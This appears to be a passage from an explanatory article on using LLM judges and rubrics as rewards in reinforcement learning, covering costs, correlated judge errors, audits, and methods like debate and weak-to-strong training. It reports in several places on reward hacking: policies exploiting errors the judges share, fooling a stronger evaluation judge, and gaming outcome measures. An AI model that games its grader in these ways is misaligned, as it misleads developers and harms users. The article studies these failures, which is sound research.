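An overall judgment may be most useful when it has no effect on the reward, like a second examiner whose marks don't count. The Scale AI researchers used such a judgment to discover that their policy had become worse. The second judge can be much more expensive because it only grades occasional samples. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much per word as the one they trained with.

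The Scale AI researchers also propose a check that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write them without seeing the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. With the weak judge, the training reward didn't reveal that peak. But the check compares the policy only with the rubric's criteria, so it can't detect whether those criteria are wrong.

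Even a judge outside the reward can become a target if the developer relies on it too often. If the developer uses that judge's scores to pick the best of 30 checkpoints, part of the winning score is luck, so the developer should test the chosen policy again on new questions. If the developer also keeps adjusting the rubric until that judge gives high scores, the judge's systematic errors start to shape the policy too, and new questions won't reveal them.

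## Millions of judgments by one judge

A single training run can require more judgments than any human panel could make. In the medical runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts at every one of 300 steps, and one small model graded them all. At about 26 criteria per rubric, the totals are:

| Judgments in one run | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
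| Answers | 64 × 8 × 300 | 153,600 |
| Verdicts on criteria | 153,600 × 26 | about 4 million |
| Comparisons, if the judge compared every pair in both orders | 64 × 300 × 28 × 2 | about 1.1 million |

A seeded knockout would halve the number of comparisons, but human judging exercises are still far smaller. In a gymnastics final with eight competitors, six execution judges give 48 scores. Schools Week describes a larger exercise in which people made 3,640 decisions about the writing of 5,251 pupils. No More Marking, the company that ran it, says one decision takes 27 to 34 seconds. At 30 seconds each, 1.1 million comparisons would take about 9,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. A long medical answer also takes longer to read than an 11-year-old's essay.

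Comparing every pair in both orders would give each answer 14 comparisons, a respectable number by the standards of human comparative judgement. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (2019) found that 10 to 14 comparisons per piece gave a reliability of 0.70, and that 0.90 took 26 to 37. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025), which analyzed 101 datasets, concluded that ten are generally enough. But the comparisons in those studies came from many people, while in training they usually come from one model. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), the judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, so it probably shares many of the policy's blind spots.

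### How human panels control error

Human panels have different examiners read the same work, so one person's quirks affect only part of the result. Gymnastics drops the highest and lowest execution scores, which limits the influence of a careless or partisan judge. Exam boards train examiners on scripts with agreed marks and later mix more of these scripts into their work. According to No More Marking's *Innovative Assessment for Schools*, the company records every judge's performance and removes the decisions of inaccurate judges. Schools can also appeal, and Tes, a British education magazine, reported that head teachers had sent back over 29,000 papers from one year's national writing test.

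Training judges to a common standard still works well when judging is automated. A developer can mix answers with known verdicts into the judge's work as often as needed. But if one model makes every judgment, discarding its decisions for inaccuracy would leave none, so the developer has to repair or replace it.

Appeals hardly carry over to training, because a policy doesn't contest unfair scores. Candidates appeal against marks that seem too low, so appeals would also miss the overly high marks that do the most damage in training.

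A developer can easily automate a panel of examiners by sending each answer to nine models and dropping the extreme scores. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose each of $n$ judges gives a score whose error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the summed errors consists of $n$ individual variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the error variance of the average:

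$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average error})=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

The table shows this as a share of a single judge's error variance:

| Correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Averaging nine judges' scores cuts the typical error by two-thirds if their errors are independent, but by only a quarter if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, the nine judges are worth $n/[1+(n-1)\rho]$ = 9/5 = 1.8 independent judges, and no panel is worth more than two. If all the judges overrate long answers by the same amount, averaging doesn't reduce that bias.

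Dropping extreme scores can make shared errors worse. Suppose six judges grade the careful answer to the bicarbonate question. Five accept the impossible base deficit and give the answer 0.77, while the sixth notices the problem and gives it 1. The average is 0.81, but dropping the highest and lowest scores lowers it to 0.77 and discards the only correct score.

The formula also applies to one judge's verdicts on one answer. In the run counted above, the judge read the whole rubric in a single request, so the halo effect could distort many verdicts at once. If the errors on 26 equally weighted criteria had a correlation of 0.2 with each other, averaging them would reduce the overall error only as much as averaging about four independent ones.

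### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member (71.8%), while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

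Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on tasks of this kind. That comparison favors people, because any mistake most annotators shared would count as the correct answer.

More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A panel of 11 that mixed leading models with small open ones was equivalent to 3.8. But its majority vote was less accurate than that of the three leading models (91.5% compared with 93.3%), because the small models were much less accurate. On a second dataset, the mixed panel did better (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

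Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked for shared errors in rubric grading. They compared language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers. Despite this difference in design, 96.0% of the verdicts from three language models repeated Jev's mistake on its 84 most confident errors on graded criteria, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. With Perplexity's Decider, a similar model from another company, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

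Some of these "errors" are debatable, because most of Jev's were on cases where the human raters had disagreed. The judges may also have lacked conventions that the raters followed. Still, pooling the verdicts helped little. No jury was clearly more accurate than its best member, and letting Jev pass its uncertain cases to a language model added at most 3.7 points. Jev was far cheaper, though, as the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much when they judged one criterion at a time. A developer can therefore easily afford nine judges, but they may provide only about two independent opinions.

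Policies can exploit weaknesses that judges share. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors, describes policies that were trained against reasoning judges and also fooled the separate, stronger judge meant to measure their true quality.

### Small judges in training

If several large judges add little, a developer might prefer one small judge. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built judges called probes. A probe feeds the question, the answer and one criterion into a small model, reads the model's internal state at the last word fragment, and uses a simple classifier to estimate the probability that the answer meets the criterion. Only the classifier needs training, and for the reward judge they trained it on GPT-4o's verdicts on 500 answers, which cost about $2.43.

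They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions, changing only the judge. They measured agreement with GPT-4o in a separate test on fixed answers, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Policy's final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 0.232 |
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
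| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter probe trained the best policy and needed 2.3 hours of judging, compared with 25 hours for the large model that wrote out its verdicts. The two largest probes agreed with GPT-4o more often but trained worse policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that these probes gave too many answers nearly the highest reward, which left GRPO little difference between answers to learn from. This is another reason not to choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers.

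The comparison is biased toward the probes because GPT-4o also graded the final policies, and the probes, unlike the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote verdicts, had learned to imitate GPT-4o. In a blind check, members of the research team preferred answers from the best probe's policy to the untrained model's in 72 of 100 cases, but they didn't compare that policy with the one from the larger judge. A probe also learns GPT-4o's mistakes, so using it alongside GPT-4o would add little independent evidence.

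### Where specialists should spend their time

A specialist would need about 38 years to check all 4 million verdicts at one minute each. A developer with a few dozen hours of specialist time could use it to revise criteria, settle disagreements between judges, or audit high-scoring answers.

Revising a criterion that applies to many prompts can have a large effect for little work. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested adding one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. A specialist could write this criterion in a few minutes, and it raised appropriateness, the score on the physicians' held-out criteria, from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, without reducing coverage.

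The result looks somewhat better than it should because the new criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria and carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group. The judge also applied the criterion badly. A second model reviewed a sample of cases in which the judge had marked it unmet for the untrained model, and found 52% of those verdicts unwarranted.

Specialists can't revise criteria for every prompt. For *ResearchRubrics* (2025), one expert wrote 20 to 43 criteria for each prompt, and a second reviewed them until both were satisfied. The collection has only 101 prompts. *RubricHub* (2026), which supplied the medical rubrics for the run counted above, has about 110,000 automatically generated rubrics.

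Having a specialist settle the judges' disagreements finds many errors but takes a lot of time. In Kohli's main test, the panel was wrong on 36.9% of the 681 items on which the judges disagreed and 9.1% of the 319 on which they all agreed. A specialist who settled every disagreement would find about 90% of the panel's errors but would have to review 68% of the items. The remaining errors, about 29, would be among the unanimous verdicts, which look the most reliable.

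Disagreement can also increase during training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a judge from the same family as the training judge. The second judge accepted and DeepSeek rejected 27.5% of the physicians' criteria before training, and between 44% and 46% after training on a weighted sum. No specialist could settle that many disputes, but a developer can count them automatically. A rising rate is a warning, and the most disputed criteria are the first to reword.

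Disagreements among judges don't reveal errors that all of them share, so specialists should probably spend most of their time reviewing a random sample of the top-scoring answers that training reinforces, including ones that every judge liked. When a fault recurs, the specialist can write a general criterion against it. Specialists can also use these reviews to estimate how far the judges share errors, since Kohli's estimate of the panel's independence settled after about 200 items.

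### What an audit of 100 answers can find

Suppose a specialist has 17 hours, enough to read 100 answers at ten minutes each. Any answer with a certain fault gets the top score in its group of eight, and the specialist always recognizes the fault. If 1% of all answers have the fault, 7.7% of the groups contain at least one faulty answer, so 7.7% of the top answers are faulty.

| Share of all answers with the fault | Share of top answers | Chance that 100 random answers miss it | Chance that 100 top answers miss it |
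|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 37% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 90% | 45% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 99% | 92% |

Reading top answers is better, but it can miss a rare fault that training later makes common. If all 100 answers the specialist reads are sound, the specialist can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of top answers have the fault. The run has 19,200 top answers, one per group, so over 500 could still be faulty.

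Faults that appear late in the run are easier to miss. A sample spread evenly over the run includes about 17 answers from the last 50 steps. If a fault first appears at step 250 and affects 10% of top answers from then on, the sample will miss it about one time in six. Small samples also make changes hard to detect. If the share of faulty top answers doubles from 5% to 10% between two audits of 100 answers each, the difference will be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time.

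An audit of top answers also misses excellent answers that the judge marked down, such as the one that corrected the base deficit. The specialist could reserve part of the sample for answers that one judge scored low and another scored high. But if every judge accepts the wrong value, they will all score the careful answer low, and the specialist will find it only by reading some low-scoring answers at random.

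## When no judge is better than the policy

Most human grading depends on examiners being able to recognize a better performance than they could give themselves. Few gymnastics judges could perform the routines they score, and a restaurant critic doesn't have to cook well. Rubric rewards depend on the same ability once a policy surpasses both the people who write the rubric and the model that applies it.

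### When judging is easier than doing

A model has a generation-verification gap if it can pick out answers that are better than the ones it typically writes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* measures this by having a model write several answers to a prompt and choose the best. The gap is the quality of the chosen answer minus the average quality of a single answer. For two answers, this equals

$$\text{gap}=\mathbb{E}\left[\,|Q_1-Q_2|\left(q-\tfrac12\right)\right]$$

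where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the answers' true qualities on a scale from 0 to 1, and $q$ is the probability that the judge prefers the better one. If the two answers always differ by 0.1 and the judge is right 60% of the time, letting it choose raises quality by 0.01.

Large differences count for more than small ones. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in nine of ten pairs, but the two answers differ by only 0.02 in each of those nine pairs and by 0.5 in the tenth. The gap is −0.016, so following this judge makes the answers worse even though it is right 90% of the time.

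The gap falls to zero if all the answers become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart, and it turns negative if the policy finds answers that fool the judge. The researchers prove that while the gap is positive, a small enough step of idealized training on the judge's preferences raises average quality.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap. The computational gap exists because checking a solution, such as each step of a written-out proof, can take much less work than finding it. The aesthetic gap is why a diner can recognize an excellent dish without knowing how to make it. The factual gap is the difference between recognizing a name and recalling it.

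*The Future of Facts* studied the factual kind by training eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognize a fact before they could state it, and with more training the gap usually closed. It also tested leading commercial models on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. For poorly documented events, these models could neither recall the right answer nor recognize it.

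The gap between judge and policy can close because the policy catches up or because the judge knows too little to help. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) predicts that the policy will catch up in any self-training, which then levels off. The judge is likely to know too little when a diagnosis is beyond current medical knowledge, since nothing it has read would help it recognize the right one. A long-term plan is also hard to judge, because the judge has to predict its consequences, which takes most of the effort of making the plan.

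When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact that a model had already learned, the model stated the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A judge with the same weakness might give credit for a treatment that doctors have since replaced.

The gap also helps judges more than it helps rubric authors. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that specifying the acceptable answers is itself a generation task. Rubric authors may recognize an unexpected answer as right when they see it, but they have to think of it first to allow for it in a rubric.

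### A judge that its pupil outgrew

*Rubric Curriculum RL* tested whether a policy can learn from a judge that writes worse than the policy does. The policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote eight short stories for each prompt. The judge was a copy of Qwen3-4B from before training, so the policy soon became the better writer. The judge compared every pair of stories on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward for that criterion was the share of the other seven stories it beat.

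Training began with a single criterion, whether the story does what the prompt asks. Every 100 steps the researchers added another, such as plot coherence or character depth, and the thirteenth and last was originality. The newest criterion carried half the weight, and the older ones shared the other half equally. The researchers chose 100 steps because, when they trained on one criterion alone, the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined, even though the stories kept improving on that criterion.

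With a fixed rubric and a separate score for each story, the win rate against the untrained model levelled off at 55–65%. With the new method, it kept rising past step 1,000 and reached about 75% by step 1,300. GPT-5.2 judged these comparisons. Three professional annotators also preferred the trained policy's stories, choosing them 70.5% of the time. Each annotator compared 500 pairs without knowing which model wrote which story, and they showed no significant preference for longer stories.

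The researchers also trained policies with only one of the two changes:

| Criteria | Judge's task | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Score each story | 57.5% |
| All at once | Compare pairs | 69.6% |
| Added gradually | Score each story | 55.7% |
| Added gradually | Compare pairs | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement came from comparing. Adding criteria gradually gained a further 4.3 points, but this could be chance because one evaluation covers only 40 pairs of stories. On a second benchmark, the full method had a much higher Elo rating than comparisons alone (1577 vs. 1195) but almost the same win rate against the untrained model (69.3% vs. 68.2%). The order of the criteria didn't seem to matter, since three random orders did at least as well as the planned one.

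On HealthBench, adding criteria gradually mattered more than scoring by comparison. Training on a fixed list of general criteria improved the score by 8.3%. Adding the criteria gradually raised the improvement to 13.4% with separate scores and 14.6% with comparisons. Rubrics written for each question improved the score by 13.5%. The researchers think comparing adds little when criteria are as concrete as "lists all side effects." They drew the health criteria partly from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the policy benefited indirectly from the physicians who wrote the test.

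These results show that a judge can keep improving a policy that already writes better than the judge does. The improvement depends on how well the judge compares answers, and a judge that writes poorly can still compare them well enough.

These results don't show how far this can go. The trained policy still won only 40% of its contests against the untrained Qwen3-8B, the next larger model in the same family, and 28% against the 14-billion-parameter version. The judge's original training data presumably included many published stories far better than anything the policy wrote, and the judge could have learned from them what good writing looks like. There are no such examples of a medical answer better than any doctor's. People also chose the criteria and could confirm that the stories had improved.

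The method worked better with larger models. A model's win rate against its own starting version rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. This is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is small.

### Grading problems the judge can't solve

Judges have more trouble when an answer depends on a chain of reasoning. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models as both writers and judges on problems with known answers. Mistakes by stronger writers were harder to catch. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

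This can remove almost all of a judge's value. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct and the judge accepts 95% of the correct ones. If it rejects 68% of the wrong answers, 75% of the answers it accepts are correct. If it rejects only 17% of them, 53% of the answers it accepts are correct, compared with 50% without a judge.

On problems that the models solved only 10–30% of the time, using a more capable judge barely improved judging accuracy. In mathematics, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and in the other subjects it hardly rose. Judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. When a judge rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake 39% of the time.

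Newer, stronger models judge better. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians checked 1,860 steps in answers, mostly proofs, that three leading models of 2025 gave to competition problems. GPT-5 judged the same steps with 86.5% accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect steps. By our calculation from its scores, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the incorrect ones. Models that were better at solving such problems generally caught more errors.

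Pandit and colleagues also found that the three models judged their own steps more accurately than they had written them, and took this as a sign that verifying is easier. This is a weak test, because a judge that accepts every step is right exactly as often as the writer was. A model is therefore more accurate as a judge than as a writer if it catches more errors than it wrongly reports.

Judges improved more from reasoning longer than from voting repeatedly. The small model gpt-oss-20B scored 59.7 when it reasoned briefly and 70.9 when it reasoned at length, while taking the majority of up to 16 brief judgments made almost no difference. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore get better results from a few judgments with long reasoning than from many brief ones.

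Being able to solve a problem doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Leading models solve high-school mathematics almost perfectly, so Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, had four of them grade 224 answers from real high-school exams, using a reference solution and a marking scheme. The models also graded 224 answers that other models had written in the style of students. The table shows how often each judge was off by two or more points:

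| Judge | Answers by models | Answers by students |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

A second human examiner regraded 50 of the students' answers and was never off by that much. Some of the judges' errors were about strictness. Of Gemini's 64 serious disagreements with the examiners, 41% were mainly about how severely to penalize a mistake, and the model often gave partial credit that the marking scheme didn't allow. A judge could probably learn these grading conventions from examples.

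The difference between the two columns is more worrying when a policy surpasses its judge. Mao and colleagues found that a language model was much worse at predicting the students' next steps than at predicting those of other models, and they suspect that unfamiliar reasoning is harder to grade. A policy's answers will usually resemble other models' writing, which should make them easier to grade. But if the policy discovers a new method, it may be as unfamiliar to the judge as a student's improvisation.

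Current judges have difficulty grading Olympiad proofs. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 48 solutions to six problems. People had planted errors in the solutions that should lose a certain number of points. Two experts agreed at 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and no model agreed with the experts that closely. Even the experts gave exactly the same mark out of 7 only 58% of the time.

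### Proofs that a computer checks

If no judge is good enough, a developer can look for a substitute. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) requires a substitute to accept only what is true, use far fewer resources than producing the answer, and remain reliable when a policy trains against it. The paper argues that only proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games like chess currently meet all three requirements.

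In October 2025, *Hard2Verify* gave the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem whose solution is hard to verify. A proof written in the language Lean avoids this difficulty because a computer checks every step. People mainly have to make sure that the formal statement it proves is the one they meant. They don't have to follow the whole argument or be better at mathematics than the model that wrote it.

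Without such a check, even correctness is expensive to judge. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) set out to compare the quality of models' proofs, which first required knowing which were correct. It reports that the leading models were too expensive to use as judges for a collection of that size, and the cheaper ones were too inaccurate or biased toward certain models.

Most medical advice can't be stated formally and proved, though parts of it can. A short program could calculate the base deficit from the patient's pH and bicarbonate and show that a base deficit of 40 is impossible, but it couldn't check whether the explanation would reassure or confuse the patient.

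### Waiting for results

Where no formal check exists, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* proposes rewarding a policy for real-world outcomes. A patient's recovery, for example, doesn't depend on how thorough the medical advice looked, so the policy can't earn this reward by impressing a judge.

The paper also states that a model can't improve beyond its judge's ability to tell good from bad, but its own simulation suggests the limit is less strict. When a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, choosing the best of 4,096 candidates gave half the improvement a perfect judge would have given. Random errors like those in the simulation slow progress without stopping it. Repeated errors are more dangerous because the policy can learn to exploit them, and the main advantage of using outcomes is avoiding such errors.

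The main disadvantage is that outcomes are noisy and slow. Suppose better advice raises the recovery rate from 70% to 75%. A trial would need about 1,250 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Training would need many such comparisons, and each patient can follow only one of the policy's 16 answers. Outcomes can also mislead if the policy influences which cases are counted. A surgeon whose ranking depends on survival rates can improve it by turning away the sickest patients.

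Grading by outcome is more practical when the outcome is quick and easy to measure, as with a program's speed or a forecast for next week. Long-term plans are among the hardest answers to judge in advance, and their results may arrive years after the policy is no longer in use.

### Letting models argue

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as another substitute in 2018. Two models argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge. The hope is that pointing out a flaw is easier than hiding it, so the judge only has to follow the argument. In the bicarbonate example, an opponent could say that a pH of 7.05 and a bicarbonate of 5 can't produce a base deficit of 40. The judge could confirm this with one calculation, even if they would never have noticed it themselves.

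Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. The debaters had read the stories and could quote from them. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without help.

These judges lacked information, but the problem in judging a superhuman policy is a lack of skill. In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues included tasks such as mathematics, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

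A method by Ospanov and colleagues uses part of the idea of debate. A model defends each possible mark for a proof, from 0 to 7, and then repeatedly rates how fair these defenses are, focusing on the most plausible marks. The resulting marks agreed with the experts' 26% more closely than those of the best earlier grader. This is at best indirect evidence for debate, because one model argues every side and there are no rebuttals.

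Debate also fails if neither side notices the flaw. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) warns that one false claim in a proof can leave every later step looking valid, with no visible sign of the error. Two copies of a policy that both accept the base deficit of 40 could argue about the dose without questioning that figure.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

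Weak-to-strong training uses a teacher that is worse than the student and relies on the student to outperform it. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels, including mistaken ones, from a model at the level of GPT-2. As *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, GPT-4 then outperformed its teacher on a range of language tasks. The researchers used the small model to stand in for people, who may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

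A likely explanation is that the strong student model already has the relevant knowledge, and the teacher's labels mainly show it which task to do. If the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern that the student can easily learn, the student doesn't copy them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists conditions that earlier theories relied on: the student has more capacity than the teacher, faces stronger constraints during training, or stops training before it learns the teacher's errors.

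The 2023 results were much weaker on predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to rubric rewards. On that task, the strong model usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap between its teacher's performance and what it could have achieved with correct labels.

Newer methods do better by discarding labels that are likely to be wrong. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a small network uses the weak teacher's internal state to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct. In several domains, students trained only on the trusted labels did nearly as well as students trained on correct answers. Using each student as the teacher for the next produced further gains.

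A developer could use the same idea to throw out verdicts that a judge probably got wrong. But a network that predicts errors presumably has to learn from cases where someone knows the right answer, and those become scarce at the top of the scale. The filter might also discard verdicts on the policy's best answers, since a judge is probably least reliable on answers beyond its own knowledge. The policy may then learn little from its best work. And if the judge is confidently wrong, as most judges would be about the base deficit, the filter may keep the wrong verdict.

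### Reviewers without superiors

Scientists at the frontier of a field also have no one more expert to judge their work, and the peers who review it usually know less about it than its author does. Climbers who repeat a route to confirm its grade are in a similar position, but they can at least test the route themselves.

Peer reviewers can find errors that the best person in the field has missed. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993 after seven years of work. Nick Katz, a referee, kept asking Wiles to explain steps he found unclear, and one question exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed about a year and Richard Taylor's help to repair it. Katz could tell when an explanation was incomplete even though he couldn't have written the proof himself.

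Ranking the best work is harder than identifying poor work. In 2014, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same 166 papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 57%, while random selection would have led it to reject about three quarters. Seven years later, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. Rejected papers with higher review scores tended to have more citations, but there was no relationship between scores and citations among accepted papers. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the pattern matches the weakness of rubrics, which are also unreliable at the top of the scale.

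Some tests avoid the problem by using questions that someone has already answered. In First Proof, the collection studied in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, the mathematicians who posed the research questions graded the models' proofs. This makes the grader an authority again, but only on questions a person has already solved.

Reviewers can also run out of energy. When Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, twelve referees worked on it for four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales wasn't satisfied and led a project to rewrite the proof so a computer could check it, which took until 2014.

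He had done the work of making his own proof checkable. A developer can train a policy to do something similar by rewarding answers that include their calculations, their sources and a description of what evidence would prove them wrong. This makes a weaker judge more useful, but if correct answers that the judge can't follow earn no reward, training will favor worse answers that the judge can follow.
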